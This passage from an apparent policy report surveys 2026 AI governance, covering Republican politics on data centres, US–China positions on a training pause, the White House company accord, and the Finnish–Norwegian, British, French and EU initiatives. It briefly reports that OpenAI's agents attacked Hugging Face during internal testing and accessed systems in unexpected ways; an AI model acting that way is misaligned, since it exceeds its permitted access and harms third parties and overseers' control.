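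Other opponents of data centres have reasons unrelated to frontier AI. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, signed restrictions on construction, arguing that data centres raise utility bills, strain the grid and reward rich corporations at taxpayers' expense. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton promised to ban centres on rural land and end their tax breaks. A company could meet these objections by paying for its own power and building elsewhere, while still training as many models. The AI Policy Institute's questions on local bans also suggest that many of these opponents are not mainly worried about AI risk.

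### Why few Republicans have sponsored limits

Most Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported the main proposals of the Sanders–Casar bill, but the bill has no Republican sponsor. Yet more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW in September that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Representative Chip Roy of Texas spoke at FLI's assembly. Senator Ted Cruz called the warnings "scary as hell" and asked for "substantially more regulation" (The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of '28*), but the bill stayed in the Senate committee he chairs.

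Trump intervened in Republican primaries during 2026 and insisted on loyalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's grip on his party is in question* (2026). A member from a safe Republican seat who opposes him has more to fear from a primary challenger than from swing voters who dislike AI. Candidates in close races had more reason to worry about swing voters, and Rogers said that "we must slow down development of AI" although Trump had endorsed him.

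Rogers lost, as did most Republican candidates whom AI safety groups supported. Republicans lost most heavily where members had the strongest electoral reasons to differ from Trump. Those who remain in the House mostly represent staunchly conservative districts where Trump is popular, and they chose his ally Jim Jordan as their leader (Los Angeles Times' *Republicans acknowledge voters rejected them* (2026)). These losses may have made Republican sponsors harder to find in the House, though they also gave the party a reason to listen to voters on AI.

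Republicans' distrust of AI companies does not always help the case for limits. According to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), some Republicans in Congress dismiss the companies' warnings as a money grab. Bannon himself accuses the companies of using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". Lawmakers who believe this have less reason to trust a call for restrictions when Amodei or Altman joins it. House Speaker Mike Johnson raised a different objection in September, when he rejected a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose the race with China.

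The bill's origins probably hurt it too. Many Republicans would hesitate to join a democratic socialist in creating a new federal department, whatever they thought of superintelligence. But even a Republican governor's milder proposal has met resistance. Florida's Republican House speaker refused to hold a vote on DeSantis's AI bill, which would require parental permission for children to use companion chatbots, and Kremer's group went to the speaker's office to protest (Spitfire News).

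After the election, Republican politicians mostly blamed their defeat on other things. Vice President JD Vance named the war with Iran, the cost of living and ties with Israel. Cruz blamed tariffs, the war and "unfettered data center construction", as Wingrove and Mason report in *GOP infighting erupts after midterm rout as 2028 hopefuls target Trump*. Hawley, who has made AI increasingly central to his politics, spoke of cuts to rural healthcare and the neglect of working people. He also tried and failed to delay the Senate leadership elections.

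Conservative activists put far more of the blame on AI. Miller and Morris (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reported Kremer as saying that Republicans had gambled on the industry's money and ignored their voters. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted the party to distance itself from Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and David Sacks. If Republican politicians share only Cruz's diagnosis, they can respond with rules on construction and electricity bills without regulating frontier AI.

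The contest for the 2028 Republican presidential nomination could widen the dispute. Vance has compared the warnings about AI to a "Trojan horse" for harmful regulation, while DeSantis and Cruz, both possible rivals, have criticised the industry. DeSantis's proposals cover privacy, children and data centres, and Cruz has called for regulation in general terms. Neither position amounts to a pause, but a primary in which candidates compete to be toughest on AI companies would make it safer for other Republicans to sponsor one.

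## The positions of the United States and Chinese governments

President Trump rejected calls to slow AI the day after Amodei's September essay appeared. China's Foreign Ministry criticised the essay a day later, but news agencies quoted nothing from its answer about how fast AI should develop. The two governments may not have refused the same thing. A government can refuse to stop alone but be willing to stop if its main rival does so under inspection. It can also refuse a joint halt or say nothing about one.

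### American policy since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was an oversight measure that included a reporting rule for AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on one of Trump's orders calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful." The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous" regulations that hinder American leadership in AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an order meant to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with differing state laws.

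In March 2026 he proposed a framework for national legislation. Its topics include children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), on AI in national security. That list does not include loss of control over AI or any limit on training.

Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models. An order that Trump signed in early June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to models before release, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Early access could help operators fix weaknesses before attackers get hold of a new model. But the developer could still use the model internally during those 30 days, even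 to help build its successor, which is the use that Amodei wants Congress to delay.

The administration has also sped up its own use of AI. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements to put eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

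But the same administration has restricted individual models. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The abrupt change of policy also affected OpenAI, and Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, describes mounting criticism of the White House over it. The June restrictions came closer to a halt than anything in Trump's orders. They suggest that the administration objects to general limits and licences, but not to every use of government power over an AI company. Amodei's November proposal for a legal power to block single models would make something similar permanent, with published thresholds.

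### Trump's replies to the calls for a slowdown

Trump first responded to the company leaders on 13 September in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He added that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). His allies called the leaders' concerns overblown or self-serving (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

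By November, Trump was willing to discuss some regulation. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day he repeated his earlier line about winning, but changed it to "whoever wins SI wins."

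SI stands for "super intelligence", which is now the administration's name for all artificial intelligence. Trump announced in October that the government would ban the term "artificial intelligence" from official documents, and in late November he said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory (RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics After Demanding AI Be Renamed* (2026)). The change makes official texts easy to misread. A "super intelligence" accord or dialogue may deal only with existing chatbots and hacking tools, and someone searching for official statements on superintelligence will now find statements about all kinds of AI.

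Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the administration's contact with China on AI, said that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". However, OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, which contradicts his first claim.

### Refusals at the United Nations

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle AI.

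Kratsios objected to who would be in charge. His objection rules out the kind of international agency that Miotti's draft treaty would set up to run a compute cap, but not an agreement between two governments that check each other, which is how the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Trump objected to what the United States would lose under a limit, and that objection would apply to either arrangement. In July 2026, between the two speeches, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* presents the summer's meetings as evidence that the two countries are moving apart.

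### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the companies' technology (Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). Each company promised to:

- set up strong internal controls that track what its AI can do;
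- create teams to run those controls;
- work with independent outside auditors;
- form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

The Czech news site iDNES.cz lists these commitments in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) and reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. The accord has no legal penalties. It also sets no limit on training, because a company could keep all four promises while training larger models as fast as it liked.

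In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump said its task was to make sure the United States continues to lead the world in AI. An official who had that task and also supervised the companies would have to choose between the two jobs if an audit found a leading model unsafe.

US officials met the six companies again on 3 December, three days after the essays by Amodei and by Altman and Brockman. The White House then published dates for the accord's first steps. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on the board committees is weaker: they "will aim" to have them meet by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers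 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

In one of the December steps, the companies are to announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes that part of the White House statement. OpenAI's agents had accessed systems in unexpected ways in July. Although Trump denies that AI could escape human control, his officials have asked companies to guard against a small-scale loss of control.

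None of these steps addresses the power to block models that Amodei proposed or the ceiling on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and Brockman also proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. The accord calls only for "minimum internal standards", a phrase that leaves open whether all six companies will adopt the same ones. The December meeting was about carrying out a September agreement, so it may not have been meant as a response to the essays.

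The value of the audits will depend on details that the White House's December statement did not settle. Each company is to hire its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. The law prescribes what financial auditors must check and punishes those who help hide fraud. No such law governs AI auditors working under a voluntary accord, and a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could hire a different one.

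### What Beijing said about the September essay

On 14 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Amodei's essay, which called for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI. "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only ..." he said, adding that this serves nobody's interest.

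Guo did not directly address the pace of AI development. "Fearmongering" could refer to Amodei's warnings about AI or to his warning that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world. The second reading is more likely because the words that follow describe relations between countries. On that reading, Guo rejected the restrictions on China and did not comment on the slowdown. His answer does not show that China refuses to slow down or that it is interested in doing so.

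News reports have attributed stronger words than these to the government. The day before Guo spoke, an editorial in *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described the essay as full of "containment provisions targeting China" and as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes a very similar phrase to Beijing. The newspaper's editorials are useful evidence of what the authorities are willing to see in print, but they do not commit the government to anything, and diplomats can ignore them in a negotiation.

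Stan also reports that the Commerce Ministry criticised the essay. In the Associated Press report that ABC News carried, however, the ministry was responding to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models through distillation. The ministry called that claim groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly in AI. If the Associated Press is right, the ministry's remarks have no bearing on a slowdown.

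The Free Press Journal's December article *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* covers a forum in Hong Kong shortly after the essays of 30 November. Despite the headline, the speakers were senior advisers and academics, not members of the government. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

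Gao did support restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions could cover some forms of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei also wants to slow. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, a difficulty for both Gao's approach and Amodei's. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting, which would help with this problem only after something had gone wrong.

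### China's own proposals and rules

China promotes international governance of AI, but describes it mostly in terms of access and equality. At the United Nations in September 2025, in the same week as Kratsios's speech, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for "sovereign equality" and for equal participation, decision-making and benefits. He also wanted to protect every country's right to develop AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025)).

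China's two main documents on AI governance are President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and a later Action Plan. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, has described the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai as the platform for cooperation under them (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026)). China wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for this work and runs training programmes for developing countries, as China Daily (2026) reported in June. Earlier that month, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)).

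These principles could allow a cap, since one limit for every country would treat them all as equals. But Chinese diplomats could argue that a cap imposed today would preserve an American lead and take away a right to development that poorer countries have barely begun to use. They could also favor a cap because it would stop a richer competitor from pulling further ahead. It is unclear from Ma's speech which of these arguments the government finds more convincing.

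China has binding domestic rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Since 1 September 2025 it has also had rules on identifying AI-generated content, which four government departments drew up (Global Times' *China actively supporting international cooperation to advance AI governance* (2025)). These rules cover services and the content they produce, and none of them caps training. China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law, but the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. If that law covered training as well as services, it would be the obvious place for a Chinese limit on training.

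Chinese officials have spoken in general terms about losing control of AI. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should cooperate to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work to set up a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks," a phrase that could cover anything from espionage to rogue agents. Xi's statement is closer to the concern of safety researchers, and he has the most power to act on it, but Xinhua did not report him proposing any specific measure.

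### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September 2026, during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese state media called the exchanges candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

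The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the American account, Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. China's statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference does not affect what the talks cover in practice, but the American name could lead readers to think that the governments had agreed to negotiate about machines that surpass people.

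Bessent described the agenda in New York in November, a week before the Shenzhen summit. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also wanted each government to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. This agenda covers oversight, but it could still be useful to people who want compute limits or a pause, because governments that cannot agree on how to test a model would have no way to check each other's compliance with a limit.

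Whether the exchange due by November took place depends on what counts as one. Bessent said in his speech that the work had begun, and UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that the Shenzhen trip was meant to advance it. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, but a conversation between presidents, though it can help a dialogue along, is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists on how to test models. The South China Morning Post's report on the Hong Kong forum, relayed by the Free Press Journal, found no sign that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, and described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

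The one specific result from the Shenzhen meeting concerns military uses of AI. According to Bessent, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Trump spoke more broadly of "joint guardrails". Trump, Bessent and Xinhua did not mention a pause, a cap or a slowdown in their public accounts of the meeting.

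Bessent distinguished the military agreement from the competition, which he said would continue. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the second-tier H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry.

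Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute has described Beijing's perspective. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The two policies can coexist if cooperation consists of warnings and shared test methods. A cap would be harder, because China would have to accept a limit from a country that was already trying to limit it by other means, and let American inspectors see how advanced Chinese chips were.

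### Whether either government has refused a joint pause

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | Trump has refused | The Foreign Ministry has not answered directly, and advisers are opposed |
| A joint, verified pause | No explicit refusal, but Trump opposes slowing AI in general | No explicit refusal or offer |
| Main reasons given | A lead over China, economic value, disbelief in the danger | Every country's right to develop AI, opposition to containment |
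| Agreed with the other government | A dialogue, an incident channel and human involvement in military decisions | The same |

Some of the reasons Trump and his officials have given against a pause would no longer apply if China offered to stop too. If inspectors could confirm that Chinese companies had also halted, "whoever wins AI, wins" would no longer be an argument for continuing. Trump's other reasons would still apply. A joint pause would put the same trillions of dollars at risk, perhaps for longer, and someone who thinks the warnings are false has no reason to want a pause on any terms. Bessent's argument would still apply in part, because attackers could keep using existing Chinese models. The American government has not explicitly refused a joint pause, but most of its stated reasons are reasons to refuse one.

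The United States' demand for a lead over China is open-ended. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

China's position is harder to judge because its government has said less. Its stated objections are mainly to unequal treatment, which a joint pause might avoid if it bound both countries and came with relief from export controls. Xi's words about human control also suggest that China might be open to such a pause. But China has prioritized development for decades, and Gao's remark suggests that this still shapes the advice its leaders receive. The Foreign Ministry may also be keeping quiet because publicly offering to stop would weaken China's bargaining position before talks began, while publicly refusing would expose it to blame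 if they failed.

A reporter could easily test this silence by asking each government whether it would halt training above a stated level if the other did the same under inspection. That question is narrower than the one Guo answered in September. The two governments could also discuss it privately in their dialogue, once they settle who will attend and when.

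## The positions of other governments and the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the countries behind it have no frontier AI developers. The text, published on the Finnish president's website, contains neither a pause nor a cap.

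### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Press counts of 21 or 22 countries probably come from counting signatures, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the text by 22 September. Some later reports list France and Austria as signatories, but neither is on the launch list. Other leaders can still sign the text.

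The signatories make three requests, each to a different audience.

| Audience | Request | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation | Train any model, and use it internally before release |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Train any model and report what goes wrong |
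| United Nations members | Explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Keep training while the states meet |

The first two requests are for oversight measures. The signatories call the tests "mandatory", but they ask companies to put them in their own protocols and do not say that a law should require them. The tests would take place before deployment, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Independent evaluators might notice such a risk, but only if they had access to the model early enough.

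The signatories note warnings that AI could advance faster than people's ability to manage its risks, but none of their requests concerns the pace of development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also notes that the declaration does not outright suggest a slowdown.

Støre went further in his own remarks, saying that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of it, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also from the President of the Republic of Finland. This supports a slowdown in principle if control is at risk, but he did not say whether the present pace is already too fast or who should slow it down.

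### Whether the threshold clause could lead to a pause

The third request is the most likely to lead to a binding limit. States that wanted to halt AI development together would need to agree on when it becomes too dangerous, check what developers are doing, and have somewhere to negotiate. The proposed institution could help with all of this. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 and the one by Altman and Brockman also rely on capability thresholds, so governments and companies might eventually settle on the same thresholds. If states had agreed in advance that a capability was dangerous, they would find it harder to meet and do nothing once a model had it.

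But the signatories ask United Nations members only to "explore" creating the institution. The Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. It also gives states no power to stop a developer.

Another weakness is that states would meet only after a model had crossed a threshold, when the dangerous capability already existed, whereas a compute cap would stop a training run before that point. They would also have to wait until somebody noticed the crossing, and OpenAI did not notice the July attack until a week after its peak. The institution could reduce this problem by setting thresholds well below the level at which a model could do serious harm.

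Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, but the agency cannot force the state to stop. An AI body on the same model would leave enforcement to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

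The idea of setting thresholds also predates the Call. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and governments met again in Seoul in May 2024. CFG, a European think tank, quotes the Seoul ministerial statement, in which governments recognised their role in "identifying thresholds" for the risks of frontier AI. More than two years later, governments had still not agreed on any thresholds, and the signatories of the Call were asking for an institution to deal with them.

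Twenty-seven countries and the European Union supported the Seoul statement, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). The countries included the United States, Britain, France, India and Japan, none of which had joined the Call at launch. Eleven of the Call's 20 countries had not signed in Seoul.

### Objections to the call

Campaigners wanted the leaders to do more. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that week but said the situation required "practical solutions". One was for every country to bar companies from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. That proposal suits the signatories' position, because Germany, Canada and Australia cannot stop a training run in California but can bar the company from selling its product to their citizens. The pressure on a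 developer would depend on how many large markets acted together, and the developer could still use the model internally.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the signatories have misunderstood the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that governments are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. He objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could already enforce laws against computer hacking and hold developers liable. He said the threat of prison or of fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible conduct. The Swiss site cash.ch carried the report.

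Enforcing existing law would be quicker than creating an institution, but prosecutors can usually act only after an offence. People who fear that a single failure could be irreversible need rules that apply earlier. Governments could do both, since prosecuting a past attack would not interfere with treaty negotiations.

President Trump objected to international control itself. The day after the launch, he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

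### Britain

Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke a few hours after Trump. In LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he described Britain as an "honest broker" that could bring countries together on "a single set of global principles and standards". He did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian call, but said his plan for the G20 would include initiatives like it.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then implemented, according to ABC Color's report on his speech, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan and India, so an agreement there would cover the countries where most frontier development takes place. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump would have to accept the text.

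Darren Jones, the former Cabinet minister who has asked for an AI treaty, said Britain should have joined its "natural allies" in signing the Call. He suggested that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because its AI Security Institute has special access to American models. This may be a reasonable trade, since the institute's tests are useful only if companies let it see their models. British officials have also told developers that they expect full visibility over new models and have threatened legislation to secure it.

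Burnham was more alarmed when he appeared before a committee of MPs on 30 November. He quoted a letter from the institute, whose experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*, they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

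His response was a proposed "Manchester Compact", for leaders to agree at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards:

- people keep control of AI systems and can identify problems and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
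- AI benefits the public, including through science and medicine.

None of these is a pause or a cap. But if the institute is right about safety techniques, an independent assessment might find a new model unsafe when nobody knows how to make it safe. The developer would then have to either stop or continue anyway. Burnham's first safeguard could be a basis for making the developer stop, but only if "intervene" includes halting a training run.

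Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the summit to act. His government will set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Smout and Piper report in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that he also said elected governments must shape AI's future. That autumn, his government had declined to support Alex Sobel's superintelligence ban.

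### France and the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting on AI safety on 9 November, with about 50 participants in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the Finnish–Norwegian call among the efforts it builds on. France has therefore endorsed the general direction of that earlier call, whether or not Macron has signed it.

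The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that evaluations would cover cyberattacks; nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks; and loss of control. A public repository would hold the non-sensitive results. Governments also plan to give whistleblowers confidential channels and to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

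Developers promised to set up mechanisms for interrupting their systems. A company could keep this promise without ever using the mechanism, because the commitments do not specify a level of danger at which it must do so. Liability rules could do more to slow development. If a company knew it would have to pay for damage a rogue model caused abroad, it would have a financial reason to delay a model it did not trust. But the commitment on liability is only to clarify the law, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties.

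The French presidency presented the text as the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response. The Paris text cites the joint safety commitments that companies had already made in Seoul. It seems to be new in that governments and companies signed the same document. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

Macron wrote that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on evaluation, incident alerts and developers' accountability (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)). However, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists only six signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States, but none of these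 four countries is on the list.

Britain has stayed off such lists before. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, India and Japan, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests" (Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*). That declaration was mostly about access and fairness, so the refusal is weak evidence of Britain's view of safety measures.

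### The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, and the European Union already requires some of the measures in it. Developers can legally exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, but campaigners could cite it as a precedent for a cap.

The Act presumes that a model above the threshold is as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the Act's extra duties apply, and they are the same for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP as for one just above 10²⁵. The threshold therefore triggers extra duties but does not limit how much compute a developer can use.

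The Commission can go further and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, regardless of how much compute the developer uses, and can fine one that does not comply. This could keep a dangerous model out of a market of about 450 million people. But the power covers only the model's availability in the European Union, so a developer elsewhere could continue training and release the model in other countries. To turn the threshold into a cap, the Union would have to amend the Act to prohibit training above it. A cap that applied only in Europe would still leave American and Chinese developers free to exceed it at home.

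### Japan, India, the Gulf states and Russia

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in Macron's meeting. She supported more exchanges between countries on risk assessment and offered the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, but said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. This suggests that Japan prefers technical cooperation to a single set of binding rules. Such a preference would be hard to reconcile with a global compute cap.

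India joined the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations between 2023 and 2025 but had not joined either of the 2026 calls when they were published. Its absence could reflect concern about losing access to AI, reluctance to join a European initiative before the United States and China do, or a slow diplomatic process. The signatories tried to address the concern about access by promising to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to the benefits.

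The Gulf states are divided. The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, and Bahrain also signed in Paris. Saudi Arabia had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts but is not on the launch list of either call. The Emirati signature does not show that the country would accept a pause, because the call it signed would let its heavy investment in data centres and AI continue.

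Russia is not listed as a signatory from Seoul, the Finnish–Norwegian call or Macron's meeting, but that alone does not show how it would respond to a pause. Although Russia has no leading frontier developer, its Security Council veto makes its position important for any plan that relies on the Council for enforcement.

### The United Nations and the Holy See

In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. He may have meant a slowdown, as Amodei and Altman did when they used the term ten days earlier, or something looser. His office gives him no power to impose a slowdown. His term ends in December 2026, and his successor can choose a different emphasis.

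Guterres supported the Finnish–Norwegian call, including its proposed institution to convene states when AI reaches capability thresholds. The Finnish announcement also reports that he considers uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks to humanity, alongside the climate and inequality crises. The measures he has endorsed therefore fall well short of that concern.

The United Nations has its own scientific advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its first thematic brief, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, Guterres invited outside experts, including those at frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work. The General Assembly asked the panel for assessments that inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel is unlikely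 to recommend a pause, though a government could cite its findings to justify one.

On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre's institute, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can impose obligations on every United Nations member, so it could legally order a halt to frontier training, but the United States or China could veto the order.

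Governments and officials have been more willing to seek binding rules on one particular use of AI, autonomous weapons. At a New York forum that six governments cosponsored that month, ministers and United Nations officials asked states to begin negotiating in November on a legally binding instrument. Such a treaty would restrict how armed forces use AI but would not stop companies from training larger models.

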